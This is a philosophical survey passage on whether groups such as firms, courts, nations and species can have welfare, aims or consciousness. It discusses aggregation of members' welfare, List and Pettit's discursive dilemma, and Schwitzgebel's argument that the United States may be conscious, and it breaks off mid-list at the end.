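# Whether Groups and Humanity as a Whole Can Have Interests or Welfare

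## What would it mean for a group to have interests of its own?

A subject's welfare is how well things go for it, and a subject has an interest in whatever would make things go better for it. Group welfare, or group well-being, is the idea that things can go well or badly for a group, such as a company, a nation, a people, or perhaps humanity. Philosophers have written a great deal about the welfare of individual people but, until a few years ago, very little about whether groups have any. In everyday speech, people assume that they do. Coaches talk about doing what is best for the team, ministers invoke the national interest, and investors complain that a merger was bad for the bank. The philosophical question is whether such statements are ever literally true of the group, beyond what is true of its members.

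In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, Takahashi (2026) describes a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. The employees and shareholders have more money, while the company has fewer assets and has gained nothing in return. Takahashi suggests that people might well say something bad has happened to the company. If they are right, the company's welfare is not just the sum of its members' welfare, since theirs rose while its own fell.

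Perhaps "bad for the company" is only shorthand for "bad for these people later on". Shareholders own the firm, so their shares are worth less when it has less in the bank, and the case only works if the extra cash outweighs that loss for each of them. Employees may lose their jobs in a few years if the firm goes under. We can rule this explanation out by supposing that the firm dwindles slowly, everybody retires content, and each employee and shareholder comes out ahead over a whole life. Some people will still feel that something went wrong for the firm, while others will feel that there is nothing left to complain about, and no further fact about the money will settle that disagreement.

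### Existence, welfare, moral status, rights

People who argue about groups often conflate four claims: that a group exists, that it has welfare, that it has moral status, and that it has rights.

Existence is the easiest of these to meet. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, points out that even Margaret Thatcher, who said that there is no such thing as society, conceded that there are families. But many things exist without faring well or badly. Few would say, for example, that it is bad for a sand dune when wind shrinks it.

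Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, according to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener give the example of a hat, which you can have obligations concerning but not obligations to. Their cases also show that intuitions about organizations are mixed. If you sign a contract with the University of Oxford and then go on holiday instead, you seem to have wronged the university, even after the staff you dealt with have left. Yet Goldman Sachs has no moral right to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil was not like killing a person. Lovett and Riedener conclude that organizations have no welfare and that, strictly, nobody owes them anything. On their view, what you seem to owe Oxford you actually owe to its members, who have an interest in taking part in a group that acts successfully.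 Takahashi, who believes in group welfare, leans towards giving groups partial moral status but treats that as a separate issue. The two issues do seem separate at first, since someone could consistently accept that the pay rise was bad for the firm and deny that this gives anybody a reason to do anything about it.

Whether a group needs welfare to have rights depends on what a right is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes two rival theories. According to the interest theory, a right protects some aspect of its holder's well-being, so a group with no welfare can have no rights as a single entity. According to the choice theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so the group needs a capacity to choose but not welfare. Legal rights are easier still to acquire, because a legal system can simply grant them. A group might also be real and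 yet have no moral rights. *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (2015) argues that even if the best social science treats organizations as persons, only individual humans have rights and duties.

A right that people hold together also doesn't show that their group has an interest of its own. The cyclists of a city might jointly have a claim to a cycle path that no single cyclist has, because one person's convenience doesn't justify the expense. That claim still rests on the interests of individual cyclists, added together. *Group rights and shared interests* compares a shared interest like this to an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which only makes the note louder. An interest of the group's own would have to be something other than the sum of its members' interests.

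### Good for the group, good for the members, good for the world

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a football club that exists to beat its rivals has an interest in dropping a player who is out of form. As a member of the club, the player shares this interest, even though as a private person he would much rather play. *How Group Lives Go Well* (2025), a paper on how to model collective welfare, discusses the same pattern on a larger scale, where individuals make sacrifices and a society progresses. The overpaying firm is the reverse case, in which the members gain and the group bears the cost.

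Neither pattern settles whether the world is better or worse for the group doing well or badly. If drug cartels can do well, a cartel having its best year ever is doing well, but the world would be better if it weren't. Something can also be valuable without being good for anyone. Lovett and Riedener think that large-scale group agency is valuable in roughly the way the Grand Canyon is, but they deny that the groups have any welfare. This makes it much harder to use intuitions as evidence of group welfare. A person who feels that something bad happened when an old orchestra disbanded may be right, but it may be bad because the world lost something valuable, even if neither the orchestra nor anyone else was harmed.

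### Kinds of group

The word "group" covers very different things: a crowd at a bus stop, left-handed people (most of whom will never meet), organizations with rules and official positions, peoples and nations, and biological species.

The philosopher Dwight Newman, whose account the encyclopedia's entry on group rights summarizes, distinguishes sets from collectivities by what happens when their membership changes. A set becomes a different set when a member leaves, whereas a collectivity stays the same one. A trade union or a university department is plainly a collectivity. Most people would say the same of a nation, even one without a state. Poles went for long periods without political independence, and people still think of Poland as one continuing thing throughout. According to the entry, whether a group seems to have this sort of identity depends partly on how people see it. That makes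 it a slightly awkward foundation for welfare, since how well someone is doing doesn't normally depend on how others see them.

A species has no official roles, makes no decisions and has no members who think of themselves as belonging to it, so it is not obvious what it would mean to benefit one. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (2025) considers two familiar answers, the survival and functioning of the species and the total or average welfare of its animals. It defends another answer, that what is good for a species is what benefits its animals, considered as part of the species and taken together.

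Wiland warns that an account of welfare that fits one kind of group, such as a nation, may not fit another, such as a friendship or the residents of an apartment building. A group's degree of organization may also be a poor guide to how much its welfare depends on that of its members. Wiland suspects that Apple, which is highly organized, and the chess players of Washington Square Park, who are hardly organized at all, both have a welfare fairly independent of their members' welfare. Families and unions are probably different, because their purpose is to look after their members.

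### What would the welfare consist in?

Philosophers built their theories of welfare for individual people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Hedonism holds that pleasure is the only thing ultimately good for anyone and pain the only thing ultimately bad. Desire theories hold that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. On the simple version, this is true even if you don't feel satisfied or never find out that you got it. Objective list theories hold that certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, improve a life whether or not the person wants them. Perfectionism, a closely related view, holds that a life goes well when its subject develops and exercises the capacities central to its nature.

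These theories disagree about whether overpaying was bad for the firm. Under hedonism, it wasn't unless firms can feel, and many philosophers hold more generally that only what can have felt experience can have welfare. Under a desire theory, it was bad if the firm has aims as a group and profit is among them, because overpaying frustrates that aim. An objective list theory that includes achievement could give the same result. For perfectionists, the answer depends on the nature of a firm. Patterson (2025) argues in *The Good Life & Group Agents* that the good of an organized group lies in realizing its own narrative identity, roughly its story of what it is, through autonomous action. On that view, the lost assets would matter only so far as the firm needed them to go on being, and acting as, the firm it takes itself to be.

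### Four positions

Whatever welfare consists in, there is a further question about how a group's welfare relates to its members' welfare. Wiland maps four answers.

Eliminativism accepts that groups exist but denies that anything is good or bad for them. Wiland finds this plausible for people waiting outside a Walmart for the doors to open. Each person could be warmer or less bored, but the queue itself could not be better or worse off, and talking as if it could is just shorthand for talking about the people in it.

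On the reductive view, a group's welfare is a mathematical function of its members' welfare alone, so anyone who has the function and a number for each member's welfare can calculate how the group is doing. Economists take this approach when they compare countries by their inhabitants' average self-reported happiness.

On the independent view, the welfare of a group's members is no part of the group's own welfare. Wiland's example is a manufacturing firm whose welfare consists solely in how many widgets it makes. A plague would be bad for the workers, and also for the firm, because sick people make fewer widgets. A vaccine would be good for both. But the workers' health only helps to cause the firm's welfare and isn't part of it. So a company's interests aren't shown to be its people's interests by the fact that the two rise and fall together, since the independent view also predicts that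 they often will.

Partialism is an intermediate view on which a group's welfare depends partly on how its members fare and partly on something else, such as success in its mission. A partialist can say that a charity with contented staff and middling results is as well off as one with weary staff and excellent results.

Wiland calls the independent view and partialism non-reductive, but does not say which view is right and expects the answer to vary with the kind of group. Some philosophers don't fit into a single category. Wayne Sumner, for example, holds that talk of a group's welfare, when it isn't just a metaphor, refers to the combined welfare of the members. Wiland reads this position as partly reductive and partly eliminativist.

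An eliminativist will say that nothing bad happened to the overpaying firm because nothing bad can happen to a firm. On any ordinary reductive view, the firm is better off, which sounds odd. On the independent view, the event can straightforwardly count as bad for the firm. On partialism, the answer depends on how much weight the members carry.

### Sums, averages and George

The reductive view needs a function, and the obvious ones have problems. Wiland takes the main examples from Bradley's *Well-being* (2015), a textbook with a chapter on aggregating welfare. If the function is a sum, a group of a billion extremely well-off people fares worse than a much larger group whose members are barely well off. With invented figures, a billion people at 100 each total 100 billion, and 200 billion people at 1 each total 200 billion. The second group therefore counts as twice as well off, mainly because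 of its size.

Averaging members' welfare removes the advantage of size, but one extremely well-off member can then outweigh everyone else. Bradley compares a population of 100 moderately well-off people with another of 99 unhappy people plus George, who is so well off that the second average is higher. Bradley gives no figures, but suppose the 100 people are at 10 each, the 99 are at −1 each, and George is at 2,000. The first group's average is 10. The second group's total is 2,000 − 99 = 1,901, so its average is 19.01. By this measure the second group is nearly twice as well off as the first, although 99 of its 100 members have lives that are going badly.

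The median would rank these two groups correctly, at 10 and −1, but it ignores how well or badly off almost everyone is. If 51 people are at 10 and 49 are in agony at −100, the median is 10, and the group ranks above one in which all 100 people are at 9. Bradley rejects the median too, and settles for the average as the most plausible measure for a population.

The George example is a bigger problem for averaging than for the reductive view as a whole. If a function stops counting any one person's welfare at 100, George's group averages 0.01, well below 10. A function that gives extra weight to the worst off would also rank George's group lower. Wiland also notes that Bradley moves from speaking of a "group" to speaking of a "population", which may be just the sort of thing that has no welfare beyond its members'. But changing the function in these ways doesn't solve the case of the overpaying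 firm. Everyone's welfare goes up in that case, and every function mentioned so far rises, or at least does not fall, when everyone's welfare rises.

### How a group could fare badly while every member fares well

A function of the members' welfare alone cannot produce this result unless it subtracts something for inequality. Suppose two partners start at 10 each, then one rises to 11 and the other to 30. Their average rises from 10 to 20.5, but if the function subtracts the gap of 19 between them, the group's welfare falls from 10 to 1.5, even though both partners gained and the function counts only their welfare. Takahashi is careful to conclude only that a group's welfare is not a function that always increases as its members' welfare does.

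A cleaner test compares two situations in which the group has the same members and each member is as well off in one as in the other. If the group can still be better off in one of the two, its welfare depends on something besides theirs, and the reductive view is false for that group. The members have to be the same because total welfare can change with their number. If 1,000 people with a welfare of 10 each are succeeded by 500 descendants with a welfare of 12 each, the average rises but the total falls from 10,000 to 6,000. A reductive theorist who favours totals will call that a decline without appealing to any group-level good.

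Any ingredient of a group's welfare beyond its members' welfare must also carry enough weight to change whether the group is doing well or badly. If a group's welfare is half its members' average welfare and half its success in its mission, then a group with members at 20 and a mission at −60 has a welfare of −20. If the weights are nine tenths and one tenth, its welfare is 12. So if a partialist gives the mission a small enough weight, in practice no group will do badly while its members flourish.

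The damage must also affect the group without affecting its members. Wiland argues that some members are directly better or worse off when their group is. If so, a failing group would make those members worse off too, though perhaps not enough to make their lives bad. The loss must also fall on the group itself, not on outsiders, future members, or the world's stock of valuable things. Ordinary speech is weak evidence on this point, since people also say that oil is good for an engine. Lovett and Riedener grant that Goldman Sachs has "interests" in the sense that a plant has an interest in good lighting, but they deny that this sense matters to moral claims.

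It is harder to show that a group is faring badly than that it is faring worse than it would have otherwise. A firm that overpays is worse off than it would have been, if it has welfare at all, but it may still be rich. Saying that it fares badly outright requires a zero point for its welfare. For a person, zero is roughly where life stops being worth living, but a company has no obvious counterpart. Insolvency is a candidate, but a solvent firm can still be pointless.

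## When does a group have aims of its own?

Overpaying can frustrate a firm's aims only if the firm has aims beyond those of its owners, managers and staff. The most influential account of how a firm could have such aims comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who define agents in general and then ask which groups fit the definition. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) defines an agent as a system that has beliefs (states representing how things are) and desires (states representing how it would like things to be), and can act on its beliefs to pursue its desires.

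On this definition, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its function in the system. It need not involve feelings, and List tentatively argues that group agents have none. Cats and bats count as agents, and robots can too. Even a thermostat arguably counts, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches on the heating. List concedes this but sees little point in describing a thermostat as an agent when a simple mechanical explanation is enough.

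A supermarket chain can have aims of its own. Its sales records function as beliefs, its profit targets function as desires, and it closes branches in response to both. If the records are wrong, it will close the wrong branch, even if everyone who works there could have pointed out the mistake. List remarks that corporations often fit the economist's model of a rational maximizer better than most people do. A court qualifies too, because it takes a view of the facts, aims to settle disputes according to law, and orders people to pay. The shoppers in a supermarket don't qualify, because although each of them has beliefs and aims, nothing plays those roles for the shoppers as a whole. Organization makes the difference, so humanity, which has no board or judges to speak for it, is a much less obvious case than a firm.

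### Why carrying a piano is not enough

When two people carry a piano downstairs together, philosophers call it joint action. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, sets out List and Pettit's conditions for the intention behind such an action. Each person intends that they get the piano down together, each intends to play their part, each does so because they believe the other has similar intentions, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Each of these attitudes belongs to one person or the other, so there is no need to treat the pair as a third party with attitudes of its own.

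In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) holds that group behaviour is never more than individuals coordinating. Spiegel draws on the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation back to early humans who had to hunt together or starve. Hunters after the same antelope share a goal and have different roles in pursuing it. People who run to the same shelter in a storm don't share a goal in this sense. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees hunting monkeys don't either, since each wants the catch for itself. As human groups grew, norms that everybody knew replaced personal coordination. For Spiegel, a country that wages war is still just many individuals synchronizing with one another, and there is no further entity that has aims.

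That may be a good history of cooperation, but it leaves open whether some ways of synchronizing produce an agent. In *Five elements of group agency* (2025), Pettit requires a group agent to pursue its goals flexibly across varied scenarios, to have members who go along with a voice that speaks for it, and to be capable of making and honouring commitments. Two people moving a piano don't have to meet these conditions, since they can disband at the foot of the stairs. A removals company has to stand by last week's quote, and when a piano falls, it has to decide whether it was at fault before it can decide whether to pay. Its answers need to be consistent, even when the people inside it disagree.

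### Three judges

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) take an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
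| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority votes contradict one another. A majority finds that each of the two conditions for liability is met, yet a majority also finds that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

The court could vote on liability alone, in which case the defendant is found not liable by two votes to one. Or it could use a premise-based procedure, in which the judges vote separately on the contract and on the breach, and the law determines the verdict from those results. Each premise has majority support, so the court holds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree.

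A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts that the guard works, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the workers let those votes decide, the company gives up the pay rise.

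The same thing can happen over months. A political party might decide by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then vote in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. A different majority may carry each vote, so a party that always follows the majority could end up promising lower taxes and more defence spending without the cuts needed to fund them.

Not every collection of people needs to resolve inconsistencies in its majority views. Townsend describes a television station that polls three viewers about showing Olympic diving. Most want the diving to replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*, but most also want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and most want to keep *Mad Men*. This is a problem for the station, but the viewers have only disagreed with one another and have nothing to resolve. The judges do, because they have a joint purpose that they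 can't carry out on the basis of a contradiction. Townsend adds that if the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, they would have to resolve the inconsistency too.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can solve this problem if it has to meet some fairly modest conditions. They consider any group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. A rule turns the members' judgments into the group's. The group's judgments must be complete, which means that for each proposition, the group accepts either that proposition or its negation. They must also be consistent, and the group must accept whatever follows logically from what it accepts.

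The first condition, universal domain, requires the rule to work for any combination of judgments the members might hold, as long as each member's judgments are complete, consistent and logically closed. Anonymity requires that it make no difference who holds which view. Systematicity requires that the group's verdict on each proposition depend only on what members think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The theorem is that no rule meets all these conditions and always gives the group a complete, consistent and logically closed set of judgments.

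The judges' case shows why. Together, anonymity and systematicity mean that the verdict on a proposition depends only on how many votes it gets, so propositions with equal support get the same verdict. Three propositions have exactly two votes: that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, and that there were not both. If the rule accepts propositions with two votes, the court accepts all three, which is a contradiction. If the rule rejects them, the court rejects "not both", so to be complete it must accept "both". That implies there was a valid contract, which the court has rejected. The argument is simpler for a group with an even number of members. If half of them accept "both" and half deny it, the claim and its denial have equal support, so the rule must accept both of them or neither.

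A group therefore can't guarantee consistency by following the majority of its members on every question, and changing the size of the required majority doesn't help unless the group is willing to leave some questions unanswered. List and Pettit describe several ways to avoid the problem, each of which gives something up. The members' views might converge. If the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those in favour are all on one side of those against, majority voting is consistent for an odd-numbered group, which ends up with the views of the person in the middle. The group could also let one person decide, which gives up anonymity. Or it could require a supermajority, but with three propositions the threshold that guarantees consistency is more than two thirds. A court of three would then need unanimity, and these judges would not decide any of the propositions.

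Finally, the group could give some questions priority and let the answers determine the rest, as the premise-based court does. This abandons systematicity. It is also the most interesting option for the question of whether groups have minds of their own, because the group now draws conclusions from what it has already accepted, whether or not its members do.

The judges' votes on both premises, together with the procedure, completely determine the court's view, so nothing supernatural is needed to explain it. Their opinions on liability alone don't determine it. In a second court, all three judges might think the contract was valid while only the third thinks there was a breach. Their individual opinions on liability would be no, no and yes, the same as in the first court. But the majority would deny the breach, so the premise-based procedure would clear the defendant. Philosophers say that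 a group's attitudes *supervene* on facts about individuals, meaning that the attitudes can't differ unless something about the individuals differs. List accordingly says in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has individualistic foundations.

Similarly, a firm's welfare might depend entirely on facts about people, including their votes, contracts and habits, without being a function of how well off those people are. So someone can hold a non-reductive view of group welfare without believing that groups exist independently of people.

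### Real agents or a useful fiction?

Economists routinely treat firms as agents, and List bases an argument for the existence of group agents on this practice. Our best theories of some social phenomena, such as how firms behave in a market, ascribe beliefs and desires to groups, so they presuppose that group agents exist. We should believe in the things our best scientific theories presuppose, unless we find a good reason not to. List concludes that we should believe in group agents unless we find such a reason.

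The obvious weak point is that people can use a description without believing it. Physicists use frictionless planes in calculations but don't think they exist. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) notes that scholars of international relations usually don't think countries really are agents, even though they model them as agents whose "desire" to cut defence spending depends on what they "believe" a rival will do.

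The opposing view is that group agency is a useful fiction, whether as a figure of speech, a modelling device, or a way of lending authority to whoever represents the group. Thomas Hobbes held a version of the last view. He thought that a group can speak only through a representative, and that when the representative is an assembly, its majority speaks for it. Pettit replies that majorities can contradict themselves, as the judges do, so "what the group thinks" can't just be shorthand for what most of its members think.

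Moen accepts all of that and still denies that there is a group mind, because members can anticipate how the procedure will use their votes. Suppose Judge 1 cares most that the defendant goes free and knows that the court will vote on the premises. Judge 1 can then pretend to think the contract is invalid, so that the court finds by two to one that there was no contract and the defendant goes free. If Judge 1 instead votes sincerely, Moen takes this to show that Judge 1 cares more about the contract question than about the result. Either way, what the judges want explains what the court does. Whoever chooses which questions go to a vote can also often determine the outcome. Social choice theorists have shown that practically any procedure short of dictatorship is open to manipulation of this kind. Moen then argues from parsimony that we shouldn't ascribe more mentality to a system than we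 need to explain its behaviour, and that the individuals' minds are enough here.

In another of Moen's cases, all three members of a group believe a proposition, but two vote against it because they dislike what would follow from it, so the group rejects it. If we treat the group as a single agent, it seems to be malfunctioning, and we have to look at the members' motives to understand what happened.

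Moen reports that Pettit's reply relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system is an agent if we can interpret it as one. If treating the firm as an agent works reliably, calling its agency a fiction adds nothing. List and Pettit also compare a group's members to neurons. They think we can't understand what a group is doing by looking only at its members, just as we can't understand what a person is doing by looking at neurons. Moen objects that people, unlike neurons, behave strategically.

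That difference is real, and it explains why we can often account for a group in terms of its members, while nobody explains a chess move neuron by neuron. But it may not be enough for Moen's argument, because it doesn't obviously show that the court has no view about liability. The ruling stands after Judge 1 retires, and a lawyer with a similar case will want to know what the court held, regardless of what Judge 1 hoped for. Moen could rightly say that the later judges have their own reasons for following precedent. The dispute is then largely about how strictly to apply parsimony. Anyone who believes in agents only where no lower-level explanation will do should probably side with Moen.

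Townsend has a different worry, about how group agents get started. Pettit says that they are made, not born. But if the judges become an agent by adopting a procedure that keeps their collective views consistent, the group cannot be what adopts it unless it is already an agent. Individuals can presumably do much of this themselves, as founders do when they sign a company's articles before the company exists. Townsend doubts that Pettit's account of this step works, and tentatively suggests that whether a group counts as a person depends partly on whether others treat it as one.

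### From aims to interests

Even if firms, courts and charities have aims, achieving those aims may not be good for them. A thermostat has a target of 20 degrees, but a cold room isn't bad for the thermostat.

Takahashi nonetheless argues that for organized groups the step is short. Firms aim to maximize profits, and charities have projects such as fighting poverty by investing in agriculture. It's hard to see how a group could have aims and projects but nothing close to a desire, especially if a desire is simply whatever plays the right role in a system. If groups do have desires, the simple desire theory implies that a charity benefits when its project succeeds. Most objective lists include achievement, and groups can achieve things. Even some versions of hedonism would include groups, if they define the relevant pleasure as an attitude of being pleased about something rather than a sensation.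 The argument assumes that one theory of welfare is true of every subject. Without that assumption, someone could accept the desire theory for people but not for firms.

Lovett and Riedener also treat organizations as agents, but deny that these agents have welfare, because they think welfare requires experience, which organizations lack. A narrower objection applies even if welfare doesn't require experience. People want many things that have nothing to do with their own lives. If you hope that a runner you once saw on television wins her next race, and she does, it's odd to say that you are better off, particularly if you never hear about it. Desire theorists can avoid this result by counting only desires about a person's own life. If we apply the same restriction to groups, many of their aims don't count. A court aims to give litigants their due, and an orphanage aims to look after children.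 When the orphanage does this well, the children benefit, but it isn't clear that anything has gone better for the orphanage.

The example of the overpaying firm is ambiguous in this way. The payout frustrated its aims only if the firm sought profit for itself. If the firm exists to enrich its shareholders and staff, the payout succeeded, and they were the ones who gained.

A defender of group welfare can reply that people live for others too. If a nurse devotes her career to her patients and they recover, she seems to have done well, and nobody says that only the patients benefited. That is fair, but the nurse's life could have gone well or badly even if she had never taken up nursing, whereas an orphanage may have no concerns apart from the purpose its founders gave it. The reply is more convincing for groups that have acquired concerns of their own, such as a charity that outlives its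 original cause, builds up reserves and looks for a new one. Even then, the charity may be looking for a new cause only because its staff want to keep their jobs.

Lovett and Riedener appeal to the members' interest in taking part in a successful group, which may also explain why a group's success seems to be good for more than its customers. They exclude people who are there under duress, such as an enslaved chef whose cooking helps a restaurant to thrive. Suppose a restaurant achieves all its aims, but everyone who works there or runs it does so unwillingly. On Lovett and Riedener's account, taking part in this success is good for none of them, and the success isn't good for the restaurant either. If Takahashi's argument from desires is right, the success is still good for the restaurant.

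A charity might exist to wipe out a disease, succeed, and close the same day. On the simple desire theory, this success benefits the charity more than anything before it, because the charity has achieved its aim. If only aims about the group's own condition count, the success greatly benefits the patients but not the charity.

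## Could a nation be conscious?

Lovett and Riedener deny that organizations have welfare mainly because they think organizations feel nothing. If a group had felt experience beyond that of its members, this objection would no longer apply, and the group could have welfare under nearly every theory of welfare, including hedonism.

The best-known candidate is the United States. Schwitzgebel argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014) that if materialism is true, the country probably has its own stream of experience. Materialism here is the view that people are conscious because their matter is organized in the right way, with no need for a soul. Schwitzgebel agrees that the conclusion is bizarre, but he reports in *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014) that about half of the prominent materialists who answered his emails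 on the subject did not rule it out.

### Awareness and experience

When an actor collapses on stage and we say that the audience was alarmed, we mean that most of the people in it were, not that the audience itself had its own experience of alarm. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, contrasts this uncontroversial way of talking with the radical claim that a group of N people can involve N + 1 streams of experience, one for each person and one for the group.

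Pettit defends group consciousness in some sense, though it's hard to tell how radical a sense. In his example, which resembles the three workers and the electrical guard, a group officially accepts three claims although each member rejects one of them. He compares the group to a statue, which is just molecules in a suitable arrangement. Schwitzgebel points out that if the group "consciously believes" the three claims only because of what its members consciously endorse, then all the experience still belongs to individual people, and Pettit has merely given a rule for crediting some of it to the group. This modest reading is probably right, since Pettit says he is setting felt experience aside.

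List also accepts that groups can be aware of things. The FBI is aware of a fact in an investigation if it has an explicit belief about that fact and can report it. List's university sleeps, in a way, when it closes for the vacation and responds only to emergencies, such as a scandal in the press. But this kind of awareness is a matter of function, like a group's beliefs and desires. Something could have it and still feel nothing, so having it doesn't show that there is anything it is like to be the university.

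### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel starts by noting that most materialists think rabbits feel pain and probably fear, since rabbit brains are a lot like ours. Most would also say that an intelligent alien was conscious if it had evolved naturally and talked and behaved much as we do, even if it had no neurons. Refusing to say so would be prejudice in favour of Earth. He then asks how strange the alien's body could be.

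Schwitzgebel imagines "supersquids" living in an ocean near Sirius. They are as clever as people, but most of a supersquid's brain is in nodes spread along its thousand tentacles, and the nodes communicate by light. Supersquids have evolved the ability to detach their tentacles and send them roaming across the sea. The nodes keep exchanging signals, so the animal goes on thinking almost as before. If it was conscious with its tentacles attached, it's hard to see why water between its parts should make a difference, so a conscious being doesn't have to be in one piece.

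Schwitzgebel also imagines "antheads", which look like woolly mammoths and act like people. They join companies, run for office and enjoy Shakespeare, although they think about ten times more slowly than we do. Instead of neurons, their heads contain ten million insects, each with its own senses and nervous system, and none of the insects knows anything about Shakespeare. Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should accept that antheads are conscious too, and therefore that a conscious being can consist of many other animals.

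A scattered creature doesn't have to be clever to be conscious. If rabbits are conscious, then presumably so is a scattered creature with a rabbit's intelligence, and Schwitzgebel thinks the United States is at least that intelligent.

He supports this with a rough calculation. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10<sup>14</sup> connections. The United States had about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. Much of what people look at is the work of other people. If 1/300 of all that stimulation counts as information passing from person to person, the total is 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> × 10<sup>8</sup> ÷ 300, which is also 10<sup>14</sup>.

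Seeing a billboard isn't much like receiving a signal from a neighbouring neuron, and Schwitzgebel grants that a large quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, since a huge download isn't conscious. How the country uses its information matters more. Its army goes around mountains. It watches for asteroids, counts its population and tells other countries where it stands on their nuclear programmes. Schwitzgebel doubts that a hamster shows more coordination. Humanity as a whole may be a weaker candidate for consciousness, because it does much less as a single unit.

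### Which step could a materialist reject?

Someone could deny that anything is conscious, including people, because the concept is confused. Schwitzgebel replies that the United States would still have whatever people and rabbits have instead. Others might reject the premise that rabbits are conscious and say that consciousness requires language. This requirement also rules out dogs and human infants, and it may not rule out the United States, which issues threats and official statements. Requiring thoughts about one's own thoughts also does little to exclude groups, since List sees no barrier to a group organizing itself to have them.

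A more popular response is to deny that the aliens would be conscious, on the grounds that consciousness depends on biology. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China forming a communications network with the same functional organization as a human brain, and he thought it absurd that the network would be conscious. If he was right, functionalism, the view that mental states consist in functional organization, is false or at least incomplete. John Searle said much the same about systems made of beer cans, wire and windmills.

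Schwitzgebel objects that neither of them explains which feature of neurons matters. Searle allows that quite different mechanisms might produce consciousness if they have the right causal powers, but he leaves it to future scientists to find out which ones do. A materialist can reasonably bet that biologists will one day find a property that brains have and countries lack. For now, though, the properties named in the best-developed proposals include complex information processing and self-monitoring, and the United States seems to have both.

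Block's network also differs from any real country because it copies a brain. Philosophers such as William Lycan and Bryce Huebner accept that a group could be conscious under hypothetical conditions like these, but they do not claim that any existing group is conscious.

Block's argument depends on readers sharing his sense of absurdity, and psychologists and philosophers have tested how common it is. List cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose participants were much less willing to attribute conscious states to groups than intentions that involved no feeling. But Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, suggest that this reluctance is partly cultural. They draw on work by Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues, who found that people in East Asia are far more willing than Westerners to attribute agency to a group.

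None of this settles the question. Huebner and colleagues warn that people's tendency to ascribe mental states to groups doesn't show that groups have them, because people ascribe mental states even to circles and triangles. Schwitzgebel adds that much of physics also sounds absurd. But anyone who rejects intuitions altogether will find it hard to make Schwitzgebel's argument, since the case for conscious antheads rests largely on how natural it seems to call them conscious. He partly concedes this, and isn't sure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or a reason to distrust grand theories of the mind.

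A materialist could also accept that both the rabbits and the aliens are conscious, and look for something else that the country lacks. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness needs extremely fast, synchronized activity that currently occurs only inside the head. If that holds for every possible mind, rabbits meet the requirement but countries don't. Schwitzgebel objects that the requirement would also exclude a planet-sized alien whose signals took hours to cross its brain, even if it was like us in other ways. Some materialists may be happy to accept that, since no such alien is known to exist.

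Fred Dretske objected, in correspondence with Schwitzgebel, that the country's representations depend on other conscious beings, much as a column of mercury indicates the temperature only because we use it as a thermometer. But citizens are parts of the country, whereas we are not parts of the thermometer. Daniel Dennett complained that a country works so differently from a person that calling it conscious is more misleading than strictly false.

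David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of the people in it and only slightly from the way they interact. If an anthead's hump contained two little people who steered it by talking to each other, it would be odd to think that there was a third mind in there. Schwitzgebel answers that the United States has hundreds of millions of people exchanging vast amounts of information, and that ordinary brains also rely heavily on specialized subsystems. A rabbit may owe its ability to spot a snake mostly to its visual system, which then passes the result on. Still, Chalmers's suggestion is the most promising of these replies, and List's argument is a more precise version of it.

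### Can a conscious whole have conscious parts?

The simplest way to exclude countries is to say that nothing conscious can have conscious parts. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam stipulated something like this for pain, to avoid the conclusion that a swarm of bees might feel pain as a single creature. Block showed that the rule has a strange result. Suppose that tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and take over the work of some neurons, doing exactly what those neurons did. You would still say that you were conscious, but the rule implies that you no longer would be.

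Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a narrower rule. A whole lacks a conscious state, even though it has the kind of organization that would normally produce one, if two conditions hold:

- Some part of the whole plays a role that requires that part to have conscious thoughts about the whole, such as what it is or what it should do.
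- The whole would lose the relevant organization if no part played a role of that kind.

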